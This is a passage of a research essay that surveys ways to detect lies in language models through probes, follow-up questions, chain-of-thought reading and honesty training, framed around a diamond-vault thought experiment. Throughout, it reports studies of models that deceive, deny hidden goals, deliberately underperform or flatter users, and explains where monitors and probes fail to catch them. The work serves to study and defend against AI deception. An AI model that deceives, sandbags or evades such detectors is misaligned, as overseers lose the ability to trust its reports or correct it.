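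The original probe did well on deception very different from its training data. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations, and Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, gives a range of 0.96 to 0.999 for a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Detecting Strategic Deception*, only the training set consists of instructed deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) classifies the insider-trading test as spontaneous deception, so the probe must have learned something more general than a reaction to one prompt about honesty.

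The results were much more uneven on the smaller model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. Natarajan and colleagues tested the probe on ten datasets and got an average AUROC of 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on a game where the prompt openly told the model to lie. It scored 0.374 on MASK questions where the model knew the facts but was under pressure to misstate them, so it usually rated a lie as more honest than an honest answer.

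Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of tokens. Prompt wording accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. A pair of prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697, but they picked that pair after seeing the test results, so the figure is optimistic. Separate probes trained on part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest of that dataset in nine cases out of ten. The activations did differ between the lies and the honest answers, but training on the general-purpose examples had produced a probe that measured some other difference.

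### What the direction might represent

When a prompt changes from "honest" to "deceptive", several things change together. The model's activations may come to reflect an aim to mislead, an instruction to lie, a mismatch between its words and its beliefs, or the role of a dishonest person. Logistic regression uses whichever of these best predicts the label, and the probe's result in the vault would depend on which one it uses.

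Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes capture an intent to deceive. The probes' success on insider trading supports this, because a model that conceals a trade is trying to hide something. If they are right, a strategic simulator that aims to make the owner believe its answer should trigger the probe, but the informed and uninformed simulators should not, because they have no such aim. The probe would then be working correctly, and its results would match the definitions of deception that require intent, but the owner would get no warning about the informed and uninformed simulators.

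The direction might instead represent the instruction to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with the label "the model lied". If *d*(honest) and *d*(deceptive) are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction, and the two instructions are equally common, the rate of agreement is

½ × [(1 − *d*(honest)) + *d*(deceptive)].

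Suppose a model lies 2 per cent of the time when told to be honest and 90 per cent of the time when told to deceive. With equal numbers of each instruction, a probe that has learned only to recognise the instruction would still look like a good lie detector, because it would classify ½ × (0.98 + 0.90) = 94 per cent of replies correctly. But on a model's own replies in a game, probes trained this way did not consistently rank lies above honest replies.

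For an informed simulator on a night of undetected theft, the two labels could disagree under both instructions. If it is told to be honest, it outputs "Yes", which is false. If it is told to deceive, it might predict the answer of a deceptive person who has watched the footage and believes that the diamond is there. That person would say "No", which is true. In that case, *d*(honest) is 1, *d*(deceptive) is 0, and the rate of agreement is 0. In ordinary use, nobody instructs the reporter to deceive, so a probe for that instruction would not flag any of the three simulators.

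#### Conflict between belief and statement

A probe that recognised a conflict between what a system represents and what it outputs would be more useful to the owner. The informed simulator contains both sides of such a conflict, the predictor's 0.03 and the reporter's "Yes", but a linear probe cannot compare them by itself.

Let *k* be +1 if the system represents the diamond as present and −1 if it represents it as gone. Let *s* be +1 if the reply is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". Belief and reply conflict when *k* and *s* have opposite signs. A linear probe on these two values computes the score α*k* + β*s* + γ. The scores of the two conflicting cases add up to 2γ, and so do the scores of the two matching cases, so no choice of weights can score both conflicting cases above both matching ones. The probe can detect the conflict only if the network has already computed whether belief and reply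 conflict and encoded the result.

A deliberate liar can use that comparison because it has to know which statements to keep consistent with its story. The informed simulator's mechanism doesn't require the comparison. The uninformed simulator has no belief about the diamond, so it has nothing to compare.

Haralambiev compared a model that hides its aims, a model trained to regard the same aims as right, and an honest baseline. The first two behave almost identically. Haralambiev derived a probe from contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and applied it at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In layers 16 to 21 of a model with seven billion parameters, the probe flagged the model hiding its aims 96 per cent of the time, the model that regarded them as right 21 per cent, and the honest baseline 33 per cent. Haralambiev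 argues that such probes detect internal conflict, which the model that regards its aims as right lacks.

The results were less clear in the other layers. In layers 10 to 15, the probe flagged the second model 67 per cent of the time and the honest baseline 83 per cent. In layers 22 to 31, the figures were 60 and 48 per cent. A detector that flags an honest model this often is useless as an alarm, though at every depth it did pick out the model hiding its aims. A different probe, applied partway through the reply, never flagged the second model when it wrote its own text, but flagged it every time when Haralambiev supplied text with the same meaning. The probe's silence therefore depended on the model's exact words as well as on what it believed. The work is a preprint by one researcher on models with four to seven billion parameters.

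The second model also differs from a human simulator because it is mistaken about whether its conduct is good, and its words fit that mistaken view. The informed simulator's words contradict its world model, which is correct. Its lack of detectable conflict would arise because information in different parts of the network is never compared, not because its beliefs are consistent.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can do much better than chance if the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour follow a pseudorandom rule, one that looks random to anyone without a secret key. But a network that follows such a rule has to apply the key, and its activations may contain the result. The proof therefore seems to limit attempts to predict the behaviour from the inputs more than attempts to read it from activations. In any case, a human simulator goes wrong whenever a person's conclusion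 would differ from what the predictor represents, and that doesn't depend on a secret key.

#### Speaking in a role

The training prompts also ask the model to pretend to be someone, and the deceptive person is further from the model's usual character than the honest one. A human simulator answers from another person's point of view too, so a probe that detects role-play might react to it. But the simulator takes the observer's view on every question, including those the observer gets right. The probe's score would be about as high for a true "Yes" as for a false one, so the owner couldn't use it to work out which nights to worry about.

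von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested how far existing probes rely on roles. They gave three language models 15 personas who reject established facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a character from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They asked each model the same questions as a persona and as a helpful assistant, and collected 8,916 replies. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored an AUROC of 0.862.

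The probe could have achieved that result by detecting the prompt alone, because every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the same persona prompt, the score fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. Another probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on stories about characters with a reason to lie, fell only from 0.941 to 0.819. So the first probe seems to have detected mainly the setting in which the model answered, while the second also detected something about the answer.

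To find out what else the probes were tracking, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth runs against some other property that usually accompanies it:

- how likely the model is to give the answer;
- whether the answer fits the beliefs of the character the model is playing;
- whether the answer complies with an instruction.

In the compliance test, a prompt might ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The two answers are then (13), which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and [11], which is wrong but in the right ones. The instruction-based probe scored 0.399 for likelihood, 0.747 for the character's beliefs and 0.170 for compliance, where it mostly rated the wrong answer in square brackets as the honest one.

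The reporter's false "Yes" has all three properties. It is the system's most likely answer, it matches the simulated observer's beliefs, and it is the kind of answer that training rewarded. A probe relying on these properties would rate the false answer as particularly honest, which is worse than failing to flag it.

von Klinski and colleagues also showed that better training examples help. They trained a probe on simple true and false statements, adding questions to which the prompt demanded a wrong answer, so that obedience no longer went with truth. It scored 0.976 with both answers under the same persona prompt. This is a truth probe, not a deception probe. Its success shows that a model playing a flat-earther still represents the Earth as round in a form that a linear probe can read.

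The researchers counted a persona's answer as false only after the model, answering as an assistant, had given the correct answer five times out of five. This procedure would misjudge a human simulator's belief, as MASK's would, because no neutral prompt gets the truth from it.

The table shows how each kind of direction would respond on a night when the diamond is gone but the footage shows it in place. This assumes that the strategic simulator represents the theft and has the goal of making the owner believe its reply.

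| What the direction represents | Informed simulator | Uninformed simulator | Strategic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to mislead | Silent | Silent | Alarm |
| Instruction to deceive | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Conflict between belief and statement | Alarm only if the network compares the two | Silent | Probably an alarm |
| Speaking in a role | Same score for true and false answers | Same score for true and false answers | Probably silent |

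### Models that learned to mislead without instructions

No published test has run these probes on a confirmed human simulator, so the nearest evidence comes from models whose training pushed them to please or convince people. An early example is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce whatever people, or a stand-in for them, rate highly. For programming problems, the stand-in was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because human evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests themselves.

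After this training, people approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the programs were barely more likely to be correct. Evaluators with ten minutes for each program accepted 47.9 per cent of the wrong ones, up from 29.6 per cent. The programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

Wen and colleagues then tried a probing method that had reached an AUROC of 99.3 per cent on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. They replaced the original linear probe with a small neural network and searched over layers and training settings. On their own model, even the best version did little better than guessing. They concluded that a method's success at detecting intended deception is poor evidence that it can detect unintended deception.

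That conclusion still seems right, but the experiment doesn't settle why the probe failed. The sleeper agent had learned to insert flaws on purpose, whereas a seven-billion-parameter model that writes a wrong program may not represent that the program is wrong. In that case, no probe could find that knowledge, and the model resembles an uninformed simulator or a system that knows even less. The model also learned which programs pass inspection, not what an honest observer would conclude about them.

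In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) checked more directly what the model knew. They first asked it science and mathematics questions with nothing else in the prompt, to find its normal answers. They then repeated each question after a short biography in which a user claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a sycophantic lie and paired it with a case in which the same user stated a different answer and the model kept its own.

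Both the researchers' own probes and probes from earlier work almost completely failed here, with AUROCs of around 0.55, although they had done well on other falsehoods. Training the model to act as an assistant had contributed to the problem. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on several kinds of factual statement scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before this training and 0.62 after it.

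Yet a single linear probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood together, including the sycophantic ones, detected all of them well. The model did represent the difference between giving its own answer and adopting the user's, but probes trained on other lies used a direction in the model's activations that did not capture it. Sycophancy is the closest of these cases to a human simulator, since the model replaces its own answer with one that a person believes. It is still easier to detect than a human simulator, because the user's belief is in the prompt and the model gives its own answer when the user says nothing. Researchers can therefore label the examples by checking whether that answer changed.

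The blog-authorship experiments mentioned earlier give another reason to doubt that every false answer leaves the same trace. The experimenters had a 32-billion-parameter model argue for the sex of the author of each of 400 blog posts and commit to an answer. It was wrong 29 per cent of the time. They then trained some copies of the model on its correct arguments and others on its incorrect ones. The two kinds of training usually had nearly the same effect on unrelated tests of honesty.

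In a stricter version, the experimenters selected persuasive arguments for the wrong sex. For 34 of these, a probe on the model's activations, taken before it began to reason, identified the author's true sex 74 per cent of the time. Training on such arguments made the model somewhat more likely to repeat official positions on questions censored in China, but didn't change its behaviour on MASK. A model can apparently learn to contradict its internal representations without becoming deceptive in general. If deception probes measure that general trait, they may detect nothing. But the experimenters didn't apply a deception probe, and the wrong answers came from the model's own faulty arguments, not from predicting anyone's opinion.

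### Probes trained on many kinds of false statement

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that probes can overcome these problems. It trains probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which it defines as statements the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. One way it establishes that a model holds a belief is to show that the model could not have done well in training without it. By that test, the informed simulator's "Yes" is a knowing falsehood, because the predictor couldn't forecast what old and new cameras will show without representing what happened in the room.

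The training set contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. The conversation or common knowledge shows which statements are false. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". These include every combination of honest and deceptive first answers with honest and deceptive replies. To succeed, a probe therefore has to respond to whether the last statement fits what came before, rather than to the word "No" or an earlier lie.

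Hollinsworth and colleagues tried four kinds of probe. The simplest averages linear probes from several layers. The most complex is a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) that combines activations from different tokens and layers. Unlike a linear probe, it could in principle compare a belief with a reply.

In many tests, researchers add a follow-up question after the answer, run the probe once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No", and subtract one score from the other. This cancels anything that raises both scores equally, such as the topic of the conversation, and would also cancel the constant effect of speaking in an observer's role.

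One test used false statements that models make without being told to lie. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on sensitive political questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected answers to 90 such questions and kept only those that another language model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. On every model they studied except the smallest, all four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98.

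This is strong evidence against the idea that probes work only on deception that somebody has requested. The probes were trained on artificial conversations and still recognised falsehoods that came from a developer's ordinary training. The political answers also resemble a human simulator's, because the model gives a reply that others approve of instead of what it has learned. However, these models sometimes answered the same questions truthfully, and the test depended on comparing the truthful answers with the false ones. They also had an official position to repeat, whereas a human simulator has to work out what someone would conclude from the evidence.

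Another test was even more similar to Ying and colleagues' sycophancy experiment. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to another answer. In one family's models with nine billion parameters or more, the most complex probe distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones almost perfectly. The older probes in Ying and colleagues' experiment had scored near chance, so this result supports their view that such probes fail because their training data is narrow, not because there is nothing to detect.

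The remaining tests used eight models in which researchers had instilled a hidden goal and a habit of denying it. All were based on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, and seven came from the work by Cooney and colleagues discussed earlier. Each model answered questions about its own goal, where a denial was false, and about goals it didn't have, where a denial was true. The complex probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that made a hidden assumption about the user's gender.

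In one comparison, two models each denied having a certain goal, but only one was lying. The transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor that read only the text could not have told them apart. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagging 3 per cent of the honest denials. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on models of this kind, so at least part of the earlier failure came from the training data and the design of the probes.

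The probe worked in only some conversations with the eighth model, which steers business customers towards an invented cloud company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so, but behaves normally towards users on a free plan. With the threshold set to flag 2 per cent of honest answers, the probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials to business customers, but only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users "believes" that it has no hidden goal. The information is somewhere in the network's weights, but the network doesn't seem to use it in conversations with free users.

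The probe did worst, with an AUROC of 0.63, on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues again suggest that the model didn't believe it had this goal until it saw the example. This is plausible, and they support it with a separate method for describing activations. But if researchers can explain each miss by saying the belief was absent, they need an independent measure of belief to test the claim that probes catch whatever a model believes to be false.

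Both misses suggest that even these better probes would fail to flag an uninformed simulator, which holds the relevant facts but hasn't drawn the conclusion. A strategic simulator that represents the theft looks much easier to catch. The informed simulator falls between the two. On the night the owner asks, it computes that the diamond is gone, so the belief is more active than it was in the conversation with the free user. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled the hidden-goal tests, they kept only lies where a separate monitor had found signs of the goal in the model's written reasoning. They removed that reasoning before applying the probe, but the model had still considered the truth before lying, which an informed simulator doesn't have to do.

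The result may therefore depend on how the network processes the follow-up question. When it processes "Yes, I answered truthfully", it could compare that claim with the predictor's 0.03 or with the 0.96 it attributes to an observer. Most of the models with hidden goals evidently did the former, because their activations differed depending on whether the denial was true. If people had also judged a simulator's answers to questions about its own honesty, training would have rewarded comparing the claim with the observer's 0.96.

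## Why questioning the model about its answer may not help

Instead of using probes, the owner could question the reporter about its "Yes". Researchers have asked models whether they just lied, asked them questions unrelated to the suspected lie, and shown their statements to copies trained to be honest. Each method has caught some false answers. But they all rely on the later answers using information that the first one left out, and a human simulator may base every answer on the same predicted human beliefs.

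### Questions after a suspected lie

Asking directly worked badly on early models. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan et al., 2023) found that GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when asked "Did you just lie?" and reaffirmed its false answers in more than 80 per cent of cases when asked follow-up questions.

They therefore wrote 48 yes-or-no questions about other things: 24 related to lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), 10 about simple facts (such as whether Venezuela is in Asia) and 14 with no clear answer, including one in an invented language. After a suspected lie, they asked one question, recorded the answer, reset the conversation and asked the next. A logistic regression then turned the 48 answers into a probability that the original statement was a lie.

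This detector was fitted to lies that GPT-3.5 told on instruction. It scored an average AUROC above 0.99 on new topics, and 0.76 on role-plays in which a character, such as a salesperson, had a reason to lie but no instruction to. On sycophantic answers, where the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, it scored 0.42, worse than guessing. That rose to 0.74 when the detector used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of its one-word answers.

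The detector seems to respond more to signs that the speaker is a liar than to falsehood itself. Its score correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in later answers. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still rated a lie as unlikely. The observer in the vault isn't a liar either, so a reporter that predicts this person's answers would say that Venezuela is not in Asia and would answer the other 47 questions as an honest person would.

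### The same reporter answers the follow-up

Suppose the owner questions the reporter the morning after the theft. She asks whether the diamond is still there, and it answers that it is. She asks whether that answer was true and how sure it is, and it replies that the answer was true and that it is about 96 per cent sure. When she asks what it is basing this on, it answers that the video shows the diamond on the pedestal and nobody going near it. It also answers that almost certainly nobody tampered with the camera, and that of course it would tell her if the diamond were gone.

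A person who had watched the footage would say the same, because anyone who believes the diamond is there also believes that "Yes" was a true answer.

Further questions don't help because the human simulator's formula doesn't use *z*, the state the predictor inferred. A new question *q* only changes which of the person's beliefs the reporter reads off. If the diamond had been safe and the footage identical, the owner would have heard the same replies. An owner who knew how the reporter worked would therefore keep the probability she had already reached from the video, 0.96.

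More probing questions have the same weakness. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their training set using thirteen categories of follow-up question, including questions about confidence, sources, consistency and what an answer implies. Another model wrote about half of the questions to suit each conversation. Such questions can catch a liar who hasn't worked out the details of a story, but the simulated observer doesn't have to maintain a story because its answers come from a coherent, mistaken picture of the room.

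The owner might ask the reporter whether it is honest. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a hypothetical model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe. When asked whether it is now completely honest, it answers yes. A simulator that predicted a better-informed person's answer might reply that it couldn't tell whether it was translating or simulating. That answer would be more useful, but it would reflect the person's doubts rather than any examination of the reporter.

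Repeating the question can mislead her too. Wang and colleagues sampled four replies to each question, using a prompt that encouraged honesty. In four of their five test settings, at least one of the four was honest more often than a single reply from an honesty-trained model. But if the vault's reporter picks its answers at random according to the person's probabilities, with a 4% chance of "No", the chance of at least one "No" among 32 replies is 1 − 0.96³² ≈ 0.73. That chance is the same whether or not anyone has taken the diamond, so an occasional "No" isn't evidence of theft.

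#### When another route is available

This argument assumes that every follow-up goes through the same simulation of a person. A language model may answer different kinds of question in different ways. For example, the model that denied knowing the user's gender behaved differently when it translated into French. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) gives another example. On censored topics, DeepSeek-R1's honesty score was 15.3 in ordinary chat and 76.9 with examples in the prompt, compared with 94.0 for GPT-4.1 Mini, the reference model. DeepSeek-R1 had evidently learned many of the facts, and it gave more of them when the format changed.

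The vault's owner can bypass the reporter by asking the predictor to forecast what a newly installed camera would show. If the forecast shows an empty pedestal, even a human simulator given that forecast would answer "No", because a person would. This fails if someone has also tampered with the new camera, which is the weakness Christiano and colleagues saw in adding sensors.

A follow-up may also change which person the reporter simulates. The reporter might answer the original question as someone glancing at the video would, then respond to "Check that carefully" as an expert reviewer would. The expert would notice more, so the answer could improve without the reporter translating the predictor's state. But this can happen only if the footage contains a clue that a human could recognise.

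### Anthropic's five settings

Wang and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of these methods. They gave the detectors no labelled examples from the test settings, because developers would have no such labels when a system knows more than they do.

| Setting | Model | How false answers arise |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A prompt assigns a role, such as campaign worker, that puts pressure on the model to misstate a fact |
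| Harm Pressure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | The model chooses the wrong option when the user seems to want the answer for a harmful purpose |
| Secret Side Constraint | Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extra training | The model obeys an instruction written in a cipher, but denies knowing about it |
| Auditing game | Claude Haiku 3.5 with extra training | The model exploits biases in the systems that score its answers, and conceals this aim |
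| Password Lock | Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extra training | Without a password, the model solves mathematics problems as a weaker model would |

In the basic method, the researchers quoted a transcript to the model that had produced it and asked it to score, from 1 to 100, whether the transcript contained a false statement. The average AUROC was 0.82. Telling the model that the transcript came from another copy of itself did not improve the result. Asking in the same conversation worked less well than quoting the transcript. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports a similar gap between classifying lies and confessing to them. It uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Models fine-tuned to classify lies scored 79.8 and 85.8 per cent, while those fine-tuned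 to confess scored 61.1 and 63.1 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to be more honest. They generated about 10,000 sets of instructions that push a model towards deception, and paired them with honest replies. One set tells a car-repair assistant to play down faults that need urgent attention. In some examples, the user asks whether the assistant has deceptive instructions, and it says it does. In others, the assistant has already told a driver not to worry about grinding brakes, and it confesses when the driver asks whether that advice was honest.

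This training raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27 to 52 per cent, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65 per cent. An honesty-trained copy was also modestly better at judging the original model's statements. With a suitable prompt, its average AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.82 without training.

Most of the classifiers flagged about 5 per cent of replies to ordinary user requests. Some of the replies contained errors, so the true false-positive rate is unclear. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that the classifiers would be useful for searching large collections of transcripts, but far from certain.

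These results depend on lies that a model tells in one context and recognises in another. Wang and colleagues trained three of the models to lie or conceal something, but not to defend the falsehoods when judging transcripts. They left the design of coherent liars, which would do both, to future work. A human simulator would be coherent without that training. If it also judges transcripts by predicting a person's verdict, it will approve every answer that the person would have given.

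### The model that imitates a weaker solver

The password-locked model, which imitates Claude Haiku 3.5 unless it sees the password, is the closest of the five to a human simulator. When Wang and colleagues quoted its solutions back to it, still without the password, it separated false from accurate ones with an AUROC of 0.87.

Its simulated follow-up turns were less informative because it also acknowledged errors in many correct solutions. If half of the solutions are wrong, the rates given earlier mean that an acknowledgement raises the probability that a solution is wrong from 0.5 to only about 0.66 (0.77 ÷ (0.77 + 0.40)).

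The 0.87 suggests that a system can learn to answer as a less able agent would and still recognise many of the resulting mistakes when asked to check them. This is encouraging because, if a reporter simulated people only when answering direct questions about the vault, quoting its answer back and asking it to check might expose the error.

However, the lock covered only solving problems, and nobody trained this model to reproduce Haiku's opinion of a finished solution. If developers trained a reporter on human answers to all kinds of questions, including whether earlier answers were right, the training would also reward it for predicting people's judgements.

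The choice of problems also made the test easier. Wang and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved at least 75 per cent of the time with the password, and that it got right at least once and wrong at least once in eight attempts without it. The locked model therefore failed on these problems only some of the time, whereas a human simulator that gives the person's best guess is wrong every time on a disagreement case. The closest equivalent would be a problem that the locked model always gets wrong, and the test excluded those.

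A mathematical solution also shows its reasoning. In one published example, the model must find the largest prime factor of the sum of nine binary numbers. It misreads the sum as a single binary number and then gives 512 as the prime, although 512 is even. Haiku itself might notice that error on rereading. Researchers would need to compare the 0.87 with Haiku's score on the same solutions to find out how much of it came from knowledge that the imitation had concealed. In the vault case, the answer is only "Yes", with no working to check, and an observer could find no flaw in the footage behind it.

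### Lies with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues doubt that password-locked models are a good test, because they suspect that most of them give wrong answers by reflex. They surveyed seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to deceive or conceal something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 models of their own, covering seven hidden behaviours, from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. These models reason in writing before they reply, and the researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But they had trained the models on such reasoning, so it might not reflect what produced the replies. As a further check, they gave some models new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about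 it. Models trained to assume the user's gender acted on that assumption in 60 per cent of cases with one base model and 78 per cent with the other. The models that deliberately underperformed at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94 per cent of new problems.

Cooney and colleagues then compared four detectors:

- the unrelated questions from Pacchiardi and colleagues;
- the earlier deception probe based on instructions to be honest or deceptive;
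- a new probe that reads activations as the model answers "did you lie in the last message?";
- another language model that reads the written reasoning and the reply.

The researchers first tried the four detectors on lies that a prompt had encouraged, using 31 models with between two billion and a trillion parameters. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The trend is in general capability rather than size. On the researchers' index, a recent Qwen model with four billion parameters ranks above the older Llama 3.3 with 70 billion.

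The detectors did much worse on the models with trained-in lies. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance, for the unrelated questions and from 0.85 to 0.52 for the earlier probe. The follow-up probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. It scored 0.85 when the instruction to conceal the user's gender came from the prompt instead of from training, so the training seems to have caused the drop, not the subject of the lie.

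A human simulator's false answers would come from training rather than from a prompt, so better detection of prompted lies is weak evidence that capable simulators will be easy to catch. Greater capability might even make simulators harder to catch, because a more capable system could more accurately predict how people would answer follow-up questions.

A follow-up question doesn't always help a probe, either. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) inserted a question about truthfulness, with the answer "Yes", before applying the probe. This greatly improved results for Llama models on one set of simple facts, made no difference on another dataset, and reduced accuracy for Qwen models across datasets.

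Direct questions can also produce false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked the standard Llama 3.3 about four hidden behaviours it had never learned, and it claimed to have them in 17.5 to 20 per cent of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 per cent of theirs.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can confirm a model's belief only if it shows up somewhere, so their tests contain only lies that are detectable in at least one setting. This kind of check would exclude a simulator whose replies and written reasoning both followed what an observer would think. To find its contrary belief, researchers would have to look beyond its answers, for example at the predictor's forecast for a new camera.

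### Whether honesty training would produce a translator

In some of Anthropic's tests, honesty training changed the models' behaviour more than prompting did. It may still not turn a human simulator into a direct translator, because developers can train only on confessions they know to be right.

The car-repair assistant's transcript contains both the instruction to play down serious faults and the reassuring advice about the brakes, so anyone who read it would say that the advice was dishonest. A simulator that predicts this verdict produces the same confession as a translator and gets the same loss. The two reporters would still have equal loss after ten thousand similar examples, which is the situation in Friedl and colleagues' first theorem. The training might also give developers false confidence in the simulator's denials in other cases, because it would confess whenever people could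 see the lie.

The password-locked model provides some evidence against this. Wang and colleagues' best combination of honesty training and prompting recovered 58 per cent of the performance the model showed when unlocked, although the training examples had nothing to do with the test. Training on unrelated material, such as code and ordinary web text, had clearly smaller effects across the settings. General honesty training can apparently move a model from imitating a weaker solver towards giving its own best answers.

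But this model already had another way of answering, because its developers had trained it to imitate Sonnet 4 when it saw the password. Adding random noise to its activations also worked extremely well, which suggests that the password lock was shallow. A reporter trained only on human labels might have no other policy to fall back on. It would have to learn to translate the predictor's state, and it wouldn't need to learn this to make confessions that people can check. A language model that learned from a lot of accurate text before its developers trained it on human judgements is a more hopeful case, since it may already have another way to answer.

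### Reading the chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If a simulator wrote "Someone watching this video would think the diamond was safe, so I should say yes", a developer could read how it reached its answer.

Reading the model's reasoning was the most successful method in Cooney and colleagues' 2026 comparison. On models trained to lie, a judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That figure overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. On prompted lies, the judge scored above 0.9 for most of the recent reasoning models, but between 0.52 and 0.60 for Llama 3.3 and several older Gemma models, which don't normally write out their reasoning before answering. Cooney and colleagues also warn that the method may become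 less reliable if more capable models learn to control what they write.

Anthropic's tests showed much smaller benefits. When Wang and colleagues turned on reasoning and showed it to a separate judge, the AUROC rose from 0.95 to 0.96 on MASK, from 0.80 to 0.84 on the secret instructions, and from 0.64 to 0.66 on the password-locked model. The password-locked scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.87, because the locked model itself was the judge in the earlier test.

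A human simulator might predict both a person's answer and their reasoning. It could write that the video shows the diamond on its pedestal and that nobody approaches it, then conclude "Yes", without mentioning the person it was simulating.

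## Whether a probe for truth would catch the mismatch

An informed simulator's activations contain the predictor's estimate of 0.03 even if its written output never mentions the theft, and a truth probe might be able to read that estimate. The owner could then compare what the system represents with the reporter's answer and investigate whenever the two disagree. She wouldn't need any sign that the system intends to mislead her.

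### Comparing the reading with the reply

Suppose the owner has a working truth probe and an alarm that goes off when the probe gives the reporter's answer a probability below 0.2. On the night of the theft, the reporter answers "Yes" and the probe gives that answer a probability of 0.03, so the alarm goes off. If the diamond had been safe and the predictor's estimate had been 0.97, the same "Yes" would not have set it off. A strategic simulator that represents the theft would also set off the alarm. A direct translator with a mistaken predictor would not, because its answer would match the predictor's estimate.

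A truth probe has to find only the network's belief, because the owner can see the reply and compare the two herself. A linear deception probe, by contrast, depends on the network having made that comparison.

The uninformed simulator, however, hasn't computed whether the theft takes place, so the probe has no such information to detect. It will still produce a number. If the diamond was present on 80 per cent of the training nights, a logistic regression that finds no useful signal will return about 0.8 every time. That won't set off the alarm, and the owner can't distinguish it from a reading based on a real signal.

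A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, might infer the theft by combining the facts about the camera and the robber. That would be useful to the owner, but it wouldn't show that the system had represented the theft. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how a model's answers and activations change during a conversation, repeats a general warning that a probe can learn to do a task itself instead of revealing what the model encodes.

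### Training on labelled statements

The most direct way to build a truth probe is to train it on statements that people have labelled true or false, as Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did in 2023. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), they gave a language model one statement at a time, recorded the activations at an internal layer, and trained a small neural network on them. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the probe failed in basic ways, for instance on statements containing "not".

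Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler statements, such as which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger and what a Spanish word means. They also included opposites, such as negated versions of the statements about cities. Their simplest probe takes the average activation for true statements, *μ*⁺, and subtracts the average for false ones, *μ*⁻:

*θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻

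The probe subtracts the dataset's average activation from the activation for a new statement to get *x*, then turns the weighted sum *θ*·*x* into a probability with the logistic function. In Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on Spanish translations.

The probes did not simply detect likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the larger model assigns the highest probability of any country to "France", even though that makes the sentence false. Among negated translations, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind.

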